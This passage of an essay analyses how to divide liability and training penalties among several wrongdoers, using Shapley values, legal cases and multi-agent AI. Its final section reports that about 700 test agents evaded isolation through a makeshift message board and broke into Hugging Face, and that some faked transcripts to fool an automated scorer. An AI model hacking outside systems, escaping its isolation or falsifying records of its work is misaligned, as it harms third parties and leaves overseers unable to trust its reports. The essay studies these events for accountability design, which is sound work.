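The fourth rule reverses the order of the degree-based charges. The degree of responsibility is high when an act was close to being necessary for the harm, while the fourth rule charges more when an act was close to being enough to cause it. Both seem reasonable grounds for blame. When the agents are identical, the Shapley value depends on neither.

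| Test | Shapley share | Degree times harm | Marginal contribution | Contribution towards a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group pays no more than a lone wrongdoer | Always | Only if any one suffices | Unless it takes all three | Only if it takes all three |
| No agent pays less because another joined | Only if it takes all three | Only if it takes all three | Only if it takes all three | Always |
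| No agent pays more than it added | Only if it takes all three | Only if it takes all three | Always | Only if it takes all three |
| Every contributor pays something | Always | Always | Only if it takes all three | Always |

No formula can pass all four tests. Suppose any one of three agents' acts is enough to cause the harm, and a lone wrongdoer would owe 120 dollars. A rule that never lowers a charge when others join must then collect at least 360 dollars from the three, so the group pays more than a lone wrongdoer would. No agent added anything to the harm, because the other two acts would have caused it anyway, so a rule that charges every contributor something charges each more than it added. Whoever sets the penalties therefore has to decide which unfairness is easiest to justify to the people who will pay.

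Tests with identical agents also can't show whether a rule charges more to an agent who deserves more blame. The degree of responsibility fails to do this for the railway bridge, where it charges A no more than B or C. A regulator should try any rule on unequal agents before adopting it.

### What people judge

In *Spreading the Blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had participants play repeated rounds of a game with three computer players. In each round, all four players counted the triangles in a complicated diagram. Three sets of participants played under different rules for how the four answers decided whether the group won or lost, and after each round they assigned responsibility to every player. Their judgements changed with the rule, and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicted them better than the other models tested.

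Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) refined this result in *Finding Fault*, which reports three experiments with teams whose members had unequal roles. Some members were complements, who both had to succeed for either to help the team, while others were substitutes, so that one success was enough. When the team lost, participants blamed a failing member more if that member's complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. A complement's success brings the failing member closer to having decided the outcome, because the pair then lacks only that member's success. Participants also took into account the number of ways a member could have become decisive, which the 1/(k + 1) formula ignores.

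These results suggest that people pay attention to the harm function, but not that they want the numbers to sum to the harm. In *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, but Not by Three or Four*, Teigen and Brun (2011) found that ratings for two people tended to sum to about 100 per cent, while ratings for members of larger groups totalled more. People therefore seem to divide a fixed total between two wrongdoers, but not among three or more.

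Acting with others can still reduce each person's punishment. Keshmirian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of Punishment in Collective Norm Violations*, found that people assigned less punishment to someone who caused a death together with others than to someone who did so alone. In their first experiment, with 1,002 participants, the reduction appeared for both intentional and accidental deaths but not for failed attempts. In two further experiments, with 752 and 479 participants, it was much smaller for offences without a victim, such as eating human flesh. Participants apparently divided punishment only when there was a harm that several people had helped cause.

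These findings are consistent with each other. If people gave a lone wrongdoer 100 points, each of two wrongdoers 50 and each of three 45, each person's figure would fall as the group grew, but the total for three would rise to 135. Such judgements match neither side's view, because they include the discount that Zimmerman rejected but don't keep to a fixed total.

The studies also can't show that the discount is fair. Zimmerman's complaint was that people wrongly think of responsibility as a pie, so he would expect studies to find that they do. The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Asking people to divide 100 points forces their answers to sum to 100, while asking for separate ratings doesn't. Some cognitive behavioural therapists use this effect on purpose by asking patients with excessive guilt to draw a pie chart of everyone responsible for an event. A regulator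 can learn from the studies which charges people are likely to resent and how an unguided jury might divide blame. It would help more to show people the charges under each rule in all three patterns and ask them to choose a rule.

Experiments with machines show why an unguided jury might be a problem. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants judged accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared an AI warning system for drivers with a purely mechanical one. Participants gave some of the responsibility to the AI system but none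 to the mechanical one, although they regarded both as tools.

Even if a machine can't deserve blame in the way a person can, that doesn't justify either pattern, because it is no reason for the machine's part of the loss to disappear or fall on the human driver. A court that relied on these intuitions would have to ask separately what the maker or operator of the machine should pay.

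## Deciding who receives the money when charges exceed the harm

A victim can normally recover a loss only once, however many people caused it. If the two polluters pay their marginal contributions, 750 is left over after the victims receive their 1,600. Either someone else has to receive the 750, or the law has to stop anyone from collecting it.

### Joint and several liability

Lawyers call this limit the one-satisfaction rule. It matters most under joint and several liability, which lets the victim demand the whole loss from any one defendant. Suppose A, B and C caused the 120-dollar loss, each one's share is 40 dollars, and C has no money.

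| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owes only its own share | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Joint and several; victim collects from A; no contribution | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| The same, but A can claim B's share from B | 80 | 40 | 0 | 120 |
| The same, but A and B split C's share | 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 |

C's insolvency hurts the victim in the first row and A or B in the others. How much A and B each lose depends on contribution, a defendant's right to recover from the others what it paid beyond its own share. The common law gave wrongdoers no such right, partly on the view that courts should not help one wrongdoer make the others share the penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff* that 39 American states and the District of Columbia had allowed contribution in some form by 1981.

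Additive shares suit contribution because the defendants are dividing exactly what the victim received. Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as the benchmark. In their salmon pond example, a small firm that had paid the victim's full loss of 120 dollars would recover 80 from the large firm and 20 from the other small one.

Under joint and several liability, a court may well enter judgment for the full 120 dollars at stake against each of three solvent defendants, but the victim can collect only 120 in total. If the victim is equally likely to pursue any of them, or if contribution later equalizes what they pay, each defendant expects to pay 40. The rule then deters no better than equal shares unless agents greatly fear being the one who pays.

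Kornhauser and Revesz showed that under negligence, joint liability gives efficient incentives, with or without contribution, if courts set due care at the efficient level, but making each defendant pay only a fixed fraction of the harm does not. Van Velthoven and van Wijck, who report this result, add that neither approach generally gives efficient incentives under strict liability. Joint liability deters better under negligence because an agent who alone falls short of due care must pay for the whole harm.

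### Four ways to handle the polluters' 750

Miceli and Segerson's rule charges each firm its marginal contribution, and the state collects the surplus as a fine. What follows compares this arrangement with three alternatives for the two polluters, assuming both can pay.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | Victims receive | State receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions, with the excess as a fine | 975 | 1,375 | 1,600 | 750 |
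| Marginal contributions, all paid to the victims | 975 | 1,375 | 2,350 | 0 |
| Marginal contributions, scaled down to the harm | 664 | 936 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Each liable for 1,600, collected once, with contribution by Shapley shares | 600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 0 |

The first two rules give the firms the same incentives, since a firm doesn't care who receives its money. The last two weaken deterrence, because each firm pays less than the harm it adds.

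Once the victims have their 1,600, they gain nothing by proving that the firms owe another 750 as a fine, and the proof is expensive because it depends on the counterfactual entries in the harm function. A public authority therefore has to bring that part of the claim, or the court has to add it without being asked. The firms and the victims would also both gain by settling privately for 1,800, because at trial the firms would pay 2,350 and the victims would get only 1,600. Such a settlement would give the state nothing, so the state's claim should survive it.

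Letting the victims keep all the charges solves the enforcement problem, but it lets them profit from being harmed. A fish farmer who would receive 2,350 for a loss of 1,600 has little reason to move the nets upstream.

If a firm can't pay in full, the order of payment matters. The charges could be split into compensation of 600 from A and 1,000 from B, plus a fine of 375 from each. If B has only 500 and the court keeps to that split, the victims get 1,100 and the state gets A's 375. If the court pays the victims first, they get the whole 1,475. The state should be paid last because there is no excess until the victims have recovered their loss.

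Charges can also total less than the harm. The two river polluters who together killed 100 fish have marginal contributions of only 30 each. In van Velthoven and van Wijck's analysis, an outsider must then make up the difference, so a state that wants both correct charges and full compensation would have to pay for the other 40 fish.

### Decoupling what defendants pay from what victims get

Even with a single injurer, it can make sense to charge one amount and award another. Polinsky and Che (1991), in *Decoupling Liability*, start from the cost of lawsuits. A victim sues only if the award exceeds the cost of going to trial, so a smaller award means fewer suits. An injurer that spends c on care expects to bear

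$$c+p(c)\,F(x)\,(y+b)$$

where p(c) is the probability of an accident, x is the award, F(x) is the proportion of victims who sue for it, y is the injurer's payment and b is its own cost of a trial. A court can lower x and raise y so that F(x)(y + b) stays the same. The injurer then takes exactly as much care as before, but fewer cases reach court.

Suppose an accident costs the victim 120 dollars. A trial costs the injurer 20 dollars and the victim between 0 and 240 dollars, with every amount equally likely.

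| | Award | Payment | Victims who sue | Injurer's expected cost per accident | Both sides' trial costs per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled | 120 | 120 | 1/2 | 70 | 40 |
| Decoupled | 60 | 260 | 1/4 | 70 | 12.50 |

One can repeat the step until the injurer's payment reaches its upper limit, which may depend on the injurer's wealth or on a view of what is fair. Assuming that injurers don't mind risk, Polinsky and Che conclude that the payment should always be at that limit.

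The best award to the victim can also exceed what the injurer pays. If the harm is very large and the injurer can't pay much, the only way to deter the injurer is to make suits more likely, so the state adds to what the victim receives. Polinsky and Che point out that people might then fabricate accidents to collect the subsidy, which is a reason to keep it small.

Settlement changes who gets the money but not the basic result. In the model, the victim makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If settling costs the injurer 5 dollars and a trial would cost it 280 in all, it will accept a demand of up to 275. A victim who could have won only 60 at trial then receives 275 for a loss of 120, and the state receives nothing. Even so, fewer victims come forward, because the injurer can ignore anyone whose trial costs exceed the 60-dollar award. A court that reviews settlements, as courts often do in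 class actions, can decouple settlement payments too.

When the victim's award would exceed the defendant's payment, the two may be unable to settle. If a victim would win 300 at trial, the defendant would pay 200, and settling saves each side 20, the victim won't accept less than 280 and the defendant won't offer more than 220. The state could close the gap by supplementing the settlement.

The savings come at the victims' expense. In the decoupled row of the table, three quarters of victims recover nothing, and those who go to trial get half their loss. Polinsky and Che leave this shortfall out of their calculation because a payment from one person to another is a transfer, not a social cost. A regulator who also wants to compensate victims can't ignore it. Underpaying victims can also cause waste. Suppose the injurer could prevent the 120-dollar harm for 50 dollars and the victim could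 prevent it for 80. A victim who expects no compensation, and fears that the injurer will be careless, spends the 80, and the injurer then has no reason to spend anything. If the victim expected full compensation, she would leave prevention to the injurer, who can do it more cheaply.

When there are several agents, the harm function determines what each should pay, while the victim's award can depend on the victim's loss and on what it takes to bring a case. When Polinsky and Che wrote, some American states already gave plaintiffs only part of the punitive damages. The plaintiff kept 67 per cent in Colorado, 40 per cent in Florida and, in some circumstances, 25 per cent in Iowa, and the rest went to the state or a public fund.

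### Thousands of small contributors: *Paroline*

Collecting the full amount from one defendant is hard to justify when there are thousands of others. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the defendant had pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse. Two of the images showed a victim known in the case as Amy, whose uncle had abused her as a child. At 17, she learned that the images were circulating online. She claimed almost $3.4 million for lost income and treatment. A federal statute required defendants to pay "the full amount of the victim's losses", but only losses that resulted from their own offence.

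Nobody could show that Amy would have lost less if Paroline had never seen the images. She didn't know who he was, and thousands of other people had the same images. The trial court applied the but-for test and awarded her nothing, but the appeals court ordered him to pay for all the losses that came from the trade in her images.

The Supreme Court rejected both results. Awarding nothing would leave a victim without a remedy because too many people had harmed her. Charging Paroline the full loss would make him pay for harm done by thousands of strangers, and he had no practical way to make them contribute. The Court also thought such an order might violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines, since restitution is partly a punishment. It told trial courts to set an amount that reflects the defendant's relative role and is neither severe nor nominal. They could consider how many other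 offenders courts had convicted or were likely to convict, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed them.

The one-satisfaction rule gave the Court another reason to avoid full liability. If Amy recovered her whole loss from a few rich defendants, the others would pay nothing and might conclude that their offence had no victim. Collecting the whole loss from one offender therefore defeats the purpose when payment is meant to teach each of them that their offence harmed someone.

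Both dissents rejected the compromise. Chief Justice Roberts thought any figure would be arbitrary. Lower courts that awarded less than the full loss had ordered payments from $50 to $530,000 in similar cases, and dividing the loss equally among an estimated 71,000 offenders would come to $47 each. He would have awarded nothing and left Congress to rewrite the statute. Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the full loss, with payments spread over time if he couldn't afford it.

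Congress amended the statute in 2018. The new text keeps the relative-role test for trafficking in such images but sets a minimum of $3,000 per defendant. It also caps the victim's total recovery at her demonstrated losses (*Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2259*, govinfo). Both provisions were still in place in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§2259 Mandatory Restitution*.

At the minimum of 3,000 dollars each, it would take more than 1,100 defendants to cover a loss of 3.4 million dollars, and without the cap, 71,000 defendants would pay 213 million. The cap stops the victim from recovering more than she lost, but an offender convicted late may owe her less than one convicted early for the same conduct. Separate penalties reduce that difference. Under a neighbouring section on govinfo, courts must impose an assessment of up to 17,000 dollars for possession and up to 35,000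 for other trafficking offences, in addition to any restitution.

### The whole sum from each, but only once: *Ahmad*

British courts take a different approach when they confiscate the proceeds of crime. In the UK Supreme Court case *R v Ahmad and another* (2014), two men had run a company that took part in a tax fraud. The fraud cost the revenue authorities £12.6 million, or £16.1 million after inflation, and the Court of Appeal had ordered each man to pay the full £16.1 million. In a second case, heard at the same time, three men had obtained goods and services on credit without paying, and each faced an order for the whole £1.6 million.

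Those three argued that they should owe a third each, or £533,333. The Court refused to divide the sum. The statute concerns what a defendant obtained, and someone who obtains property jointly with others has obtained all of it. A court also can't divide a sum equally if it doesn't know how many people should share it. In the tax fraud, nobody knew how many accomplices there had been or how they had split the money, and the defendants had lied about it.

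But the Court accepted that the state must not take the same proceeds twice, which would be a disproportionate interference with property under the European Convention on Human Rights. Each order therefore had to include a condition that the state would not enforce it for any amount already recovered under another order for the same joint benefit. If one of the two men paid £12.6 million, both would remain liable for the remaining £3.5 million, and a payment by either would reduce what both owed.

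One conspirator may therefore pay everything while another pays nothing. The Court thought this was a normal consequence of committing crimes together and saw no need to correct it. It cited a 1725 case in which two highwaymen fell out over their takings and one asked a court to settle the accounts, which the court refused to do.

The orders against the two men add up to £32.2 million, but the state can collect at most £16.1 million in total. Making each man liable for the full amount protects the state against defendants who hide money or can't pay. But neither man is certain to lose £16.1 million, so the orders deter less than their amounts suggest. The orders are also based on the defendants' benefit, which in theft or fraud is often close to the victim's loss. A polluter may gain far more or far less than the harm it does, so anyone adapting the *Ahmad* order to pollution would have to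 base it on the harm instead.

### Letting the victim keep three times the loss

Under American antitrust law, a customer who paid too much because of a cartel can recover three times the loss, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee. Because the extra money goes to the customer, private parties have a strong reason to uncover cartels. The one-satisfaction rule still applies in a sense, but full recovery for a loss of 120 dollars is 360 dollars.

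In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a defendant who pays treble damages for price fixing cannot make the other cartel members share them. A construction company in New Orleans had sued one supplier of ready-mix concrete for fixing prices, and the supplier sought contribution from three competitors that the customer believed had joined in. Congress had not provided for contribution, and the Court thought treble damages showed that Congress meant to punish and deter wrongdoers, not to ease their liability. The Court also found that federal courts had no general power to create a right to contribution.

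The Court set out the policy arguments but left Congress to decide between them. Supporters of contribution thought it fair that everyone who took part should pay. They also expected it to help enforcement, because a defendant facing all the damages would have a reason to produce evidence against the others. Opponents replied that the risk of paying everything alone might be a stronger deterrent, and compared joining a cartel to Russian roulette. A penalty of that size might also discourage firms from making legitimate agreements. If courts allowed contribution, they would have to decide whether to divide the damages equally or by market share, profit, sales or role in the conspiracy. The European Union's directive on cartel damages raised the same problem, and Napel and Welter proposed using the Shapley value to solve it.

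Trebling damages can make up for a low chance of detection or for the difference between an agent's share and its marginal contribution, but not for both at once. Suppose a cartel of three firms costs a customer 120 dollars, and all three are needed to raise the price. If the customer always sues one firm, chosen at random, for treble damages of 360 dollars, each firm expects to pay 120, which equals its marginal contribution. If the customer discovers only one cartel in three, each firm expects to pay 40, and damages would have to be nine times the harm to bring that back to 120. The factor also stays at three regardless of the number of firms. With two firms and certain detection, each would expect to pay 180 dollars, though its marginal contribution would still be 120.

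Denying contribution also pressures defendants to settle early. Suppose the customer sues all three firms for 360 dollars, and B and C settle for 20 each. If the court deducts only what they paid, A faces a claim of 320 and can't recover any of it from them. Each firm therefore wants to settle before the others do, even if it has a good defence. Allowing claims against firms that have settled would remove this pressure, but settling would then protect firms less, so they might choose not to. The judges in *Texas Industries* noted that the lawyers and commentators disagreed strongly about both points.

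Decoupling can keep the penalty while reducing the customer's windfall. The cartel would still pay 360 dollars, but the customer would receive 120 plus whatever reward is needed to encourage lawsuits, and the state would keep the rest. Polinsky and Che mention earlier proposals to decouple antitrust damages. Under such a scheme, courts would need to supervise settlements, since otherwise the parties could bargain over the state's share as well.

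### Which rule fits which purpose

| Purpose | What each defendant owes | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensate the victim even if some defendants can't pay | The whole loss, with contribution by additive shares | The victim, once |
| Deter agents whose acts reinforce each other | Its marginal contribution | The victim up to the loss, then the state |
| Encourage victims to expose hidden wrongs | A multiple of the loss | The victim, up to the loss and a reward for suing; the state takes the rest |
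| Recover the proceeds of a joint crime | The whole benefit | The state, once |
| Make each of thousands of minor offenders pay something | An amount for its relative role, with a minimum | The victim, until fully paid; any fine is separate |

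## Applying the steps to harm caused by many AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually based on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks with little human supervision. It may browse websites, run code or pass part of its work to other agents. An agent owns nothing, so a person or company has to pay any fine for what it did. The developer can also penalise the agent itself by lowering its score in training.

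When fines on several companies total more than the loss, somebody has to receive the excess. A training penalty is only a number that makes some behaviour less likely in future. It doesn't compensate a victim or create a surplus for anyone to collect, so the penalties on several agents don't have to sum to the harm.

A regulator must first decide whom to fine. Candidates include the developer, the business that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns against simply borrowing the law of agency, under which a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much they control it. Operators could then escape liability by not controlling their programs. He suggests considering how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm matters for deterrence and resources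 matter for compensation, but the party best able to prevent harm may not be the one with the most resources. For example, a small developer may know about a defect but have no money to compensate victims, while a large customer has the money but doesn't know about the defect. Kolt gives no formula for turning his criteria into shares.

### Penalties in a training reward

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn a joint task by trial and error. After each attempt, every agent receives a reward, and training makes the acts that led to high rewards more common. The simplest scheme uses the whole team's result as each agent's reward. If three careless acts are needed to cause the 120-dollar harm, each careless agent loses 120 points. Like Segerson's ambient tax, this makes each agent bear the full effect of its own act, but that effect can be hard to detect. If 700 agents each shift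 the result at random by about 1 point, the other 699 together shift it by about 26, so an agent needs many attempts to learn what its own act did.

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, proposed a solution now known as difference rewards. Each agent receives

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z\text{ with agent }i\text{'s act replaced by a default})$$

where z lists what all the agents did and G is the team's result. If G is minus the harm, D is minus the agent's marginal contribution. As with Miceli and Segerson's credit, the agent can't affect the subtracted term, so any choice that raises its reward raises the team's result by the same amount. The default act serves as the baseline, and might mean doing nothing or taking due care.

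COMA, a training method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, takes the reward for an agent's act and subtracts the average reward over all the acts the agent might have chosen, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. Suppose two agents are careless, a third is careless half the time, and the harm occurs only if all three are careless. Difference rewards give the third agent −120 for carelessness and 0 for care, while COMA gives it −60 and +60. The gap is 120 either way, and only the gap affects what the agent learns, so the total of these rewards across all agents doesn't matter.

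Penalizing one agent by more than its marginal contribution to the harm can stop useful work if the excess is large enough, even though no money changes hands. If a task is worth 100 points and adds 90 points of harm, the agent will still be willing to do it with a penalty of 90, but will learn to refuse it with a penalty of 180.

Difference rewards also share the weakness of marginal contributions when acts are redundant. If any two careless acts are enough to cause the harm and all three agents are careless, no agent can change its penalty by changing its own act. Random variation during training helps because it sometimes makes one agent's act decisive. If each of the others is careful a tenth of the time, an agent's carelessness decides the outcome 18 per cent of the time, and its expected penalty is 21.60. If the others are careful half the time, the expected penalty rises to 60, which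 was also the agent's Banzhaf score. Since care costs 50, the agent learns to take care only in the second case.

Under Shapley-based rewards, each agent in this situation would lose 40 points, with no random variation. That is enough to make care worthwhile if taking care lowers an agent's reward by 30 points. But if the harm requires all three careless acts and taking care lowers the reward by 50, a 40-point penalty is too low, as the 40-dollar charge was. Difference rewards are therefore better when acts reinforce each other, while Shapley shares can do better when acts are redundant and the agents rarely try alternatives.

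*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training teams of language-model agents on Shapley shares of the team's score. It claims that an agent earns almost no marginal credit for duplicating another's work and can't raise its share by sabotaging others, but neither protection is reliable. Suppose two agents do the same work, and either alone could earn the team 120 points. The Shapley value gives each of them 60, although the second added nothing. If one then disables the other, the team still earns 120 and the saboteur's share rises to 120, unless the evaluator works out what the disabled agent would have earned without interference. Difference rewards remove the gain from copying, since both agents get zero, but they need the same safeguard against sabotage.

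*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares single-step and Shapley attribution for the steps of a failed run. It reruns the run many times, keeping some steps as they originally happened. Suppose the run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Each step seems to account for the whole failure when the other is held at its bad value, so the two effects sum to about 2. When the other step varies between reruns, each effect is close to 0. The Shapley value gives each step 0.5. The sum of 2 is the right one for training because correcting either step would have prevented the failure, but *Causal Agent Replay* treats the equal split as the truth.

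The Shapley estimate also needs far more reruns. With 20 steps, 1,000 random orders and 10 reruns for each set of fixed steps, it takes about 200,000, while changing each step on its own, with 10 reruns each, takes about 200. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that all such methods rely on values for situations that never occurred, and looks instead at what the agents passed to one another in the actual run. Those exchanges can show whose work the others used, but not whether the result would have been the same without it.

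### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

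Suppose the 700 agents were identical and the loss was $700,000, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The charges under the threshold formula for the degree of responsibility then vary widely with how many agents the intrusion needed.

| Agents needed | Degree of each | Sum of degrees | Charge on each, by degree | Total, by degree | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/700 | 1 | 1,000 | 700,000 | 1,000 |
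| 350 | 1/351 | about 2 | 1,994 | 1.4 million | 1,000 |
| 690 | 1/11 | about 64 | 63,636 | 44.5 million | 1,000 |
| 700 | 1 | 700 | 700,000 | 490 million | 1,000 |

Nobody knows which row is right. METR thinks the agents on the board reached some milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, which suggests that one was not enough. METR also says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped. Hundreds of agents joined only after others had made the first breakthrough, so probably not all 700 were needed.

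A small doubt about how many agents the intrusion needed can account for most of the degree-based charge. If a regulator is 99 per cent sure that it needed 350 agents but allows a 1 per cent chance that it needed all 700, the expected sum of the degrees rises from about 2 to about 9. The sum also depends on how many agents took part, and METR's figure for that is approximate. If the intrusion needed 690 agents, the degrees sum to 690 if exactly 690 took part, but to about 34 if 710 did. The same difference changes a Shapley share only from 1,014 dollars to 986.

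Shapley shares of 1/700 assume that the agents were interchangeable, and METR's findings suggest that they weren't. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work traceable to it. Suppose the intrusion needed this coordinator and any 350 of the other 699 agents. The coordinator then completes the harm in half of all the orders in which the agents could join, so its Shapley share is 350,000 dollars and each of the others owes about 501 dollars. The coordinator's degree of responsibility is 1.

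But sending many assignments doesn't make an agent necessary. By the day the attack took off, this agent's share of assignments had fallen to about 5 per cent and other coordinators had become more active. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once the main coordinators' runs had ended, but many other agents stopped at the same time, so the drop doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered. Willing participants were easy to find, since over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

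The answers to these questions don't change what OpenAI should pay, because it ran all the agents. As with any common owner, a regulator should charge it once for the harm, which is 700,000 dollars in this example. If the regulator charged for each agent separately, the total under the degree of responsibility would be between 700,000 and 490 million dollars. Under marginal contribution, the total would be zero unless all 700 agents had been needed to cause the harm.

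Dividing blame among individual agents is also of limited use in training, because a developer retrains the model and the change affects every later copy. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

If two companies had owned the two models, the split would have mattered. Suppose one owned 665 of the 700 agents and the other owned 35, and a court calculated the Shapley value treating each company as a single agent. If 35 agents or fewer were enough to cause the harm, either company's agents could have caused it alone, so each company would owe half. If it took between 36 and 665, the larger owner would owe everything. If it took more than 665, each would again owe half. Calculating a share for each agent instead, then adding up each owner's shares, gives 95 and 5 per cent in every case.

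The records had flaws as well. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked records of what the agent had done, though METR found only small tests. The agents were trying to mislead the automated scorer they expected to read the transcripts. A training penalty that relies on transcripts could likewise teach agents to falsify them. The transcripts were also so long that METR had to use AI systems to analyse them, which made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice.

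### Tracing a failure to an agent

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can find the agent responsible for a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts read the logs and marked the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. This took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

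The researchers then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to do the same job. It named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time when it read the whole log at once. Random guessing would have been right 29 per cent of the time for automatically generated teams and 12 per cent for a hand-built one. Going through the log one step at a time was the best method for finding the exact step, but it succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero. *AgenTracer* (2025), *DoVer* (2025) and *DeFA* (2026) report further tests on the same benchmark.

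| Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each task | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *AgenTracer*, seven models | 36–67% | 2–34% |
| *DoVer*, GPT-5 with improved instructions | – | about 20% |
| *DeFA*, step-by-step method with three models | 41–47% | 22–27% |

Most of these figures are for models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't be enough to set penalties. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses Who&When and two other benchmarks, Correct-Error and TraceElephant, and in all three every failed run has one responsible agent and one decisive step. In Who&When, a mistake is decisive if correcting it would have led to success, assuming that all later steps then went right. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one gets the label. Suppose two agents are involved in a loss of 120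 dollars:

| What went wrong | Benchmark blames | Shapley shares | Degree times harm | Marginal contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first agent made a mistake | First agent | 120 and 0 | 120 and 0 | 120 and 0 |
| Both did, and it took both mistakes | First agent | 60 and 60 | 120 and 120 | 120 and 120 |
| Both did, and either was enough | First agent | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 | 0 and 0 |

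The label agrees with the penalty rules only when there was a single mistake, and in that case all the rules give the same answer. When both agents made mistakes, a judge that matched the labels perfectly would never penalize the second agent.

Newer benchmarks address some of these problems. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers took successful runs, inserted an error into each and kept those that then failed. This removes most of the doubt about which agent was responsible, but it leaves out failures with redundant causes, because every inserted error was decisive. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the inserted error without any real checking. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several people's judgements of which steps contributed to a failure, which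 is closer to what someone dividing blame needs.

Errors this large in tracing harm to the responsible agent weaken deterrence and make innocent parties pay. Suppose three agents have different owners, and one agent carelessly causes a loss of 120 dollars. A judge names the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random.

| Rule | Careless agent's owner expects to pay | Each other owner expects to pay | Total |
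|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tracing | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| The agent named by the judge owes 120 | 64 | 28 | 120 |
| The agent named by the judge owes 224 | 120 | 52 | 224 |
| Each owes 40, with no tracing | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Even this unreliable judge does better than equal division, since the careless owner expects to pay more and the others less. Raising the charge to 224 dollars, which is the harm divided by the judge's accuracy, restores the right incentive for the careless owner. But Shavell's version of that correction was for cases where nobody else pays when the injurer escapes. Here an innocent owner pays instead, so the higher charge nearly doubles each innocent owner's expected payment. Under Blackstone consistency, a court charges each agent no more than the least blame that fits the evidence, so if the court can't rule out any of the three agents, it charges none of them.

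Errors affect the three rules differently. Under marginal contribution, a judge who wrongly thinks that another agent would have caused the failure anyway reduces the charge from 120 dollars to nothing. Under the degree of responsibility, the same mistake reduces it from 120 to 60, and in the Hugging Face example small errors in the counts changed the total about twentyfold. Errors in a Shapley calculation change how much each agent pays but never the total, so the victim is still fully compensated. Tracing also works better over many cases than in one. In the hand-built system, every method that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough for a company deciding which agent to fix, but not for a court deciding a single case.

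### Harm that crosses several companies' agents

When a single company runs all the agents, a court can avoid most of this tracing by charging the company once. It can't do this when the agents belong to different companies. In a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan describes an agent from company X that hands a task to an agent from company Y, which calls on one from company Z. No person chose this combination, and the harm may come from how the agents interact. A California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't settle how X, Y and Z should divide the damages.

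Srinivasan suggests three possible rules: joint and several liability, division in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the agent that delegated the task is primarily responsible. Under each rule, the companies' payments sum to the loss if the companies can pay and the victim recovers only once. The rules therefore have the usual drawback of additive shares when the loss would not have happened without all three agents.

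The Shapley value supports the presumption against X when each stage adds damage that depends on the earlier ones, as with the three successive injurers, because X then owes the most. But if all 120 dollars of damage occurs at the last stage, each company owes 40, and singling out X is harder to justify.

Srinivasan also wants the law to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. These logs would help establish what happened, but the harm function also requires knowing what would have happened without each agent. Investigators can test this more easily with software than with rivers or fires, because they can run the software again with one agent replaced, but they need access to the model. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved, and METR couldn't query it. A logging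 rule should therefore also require companies to preserve the models.

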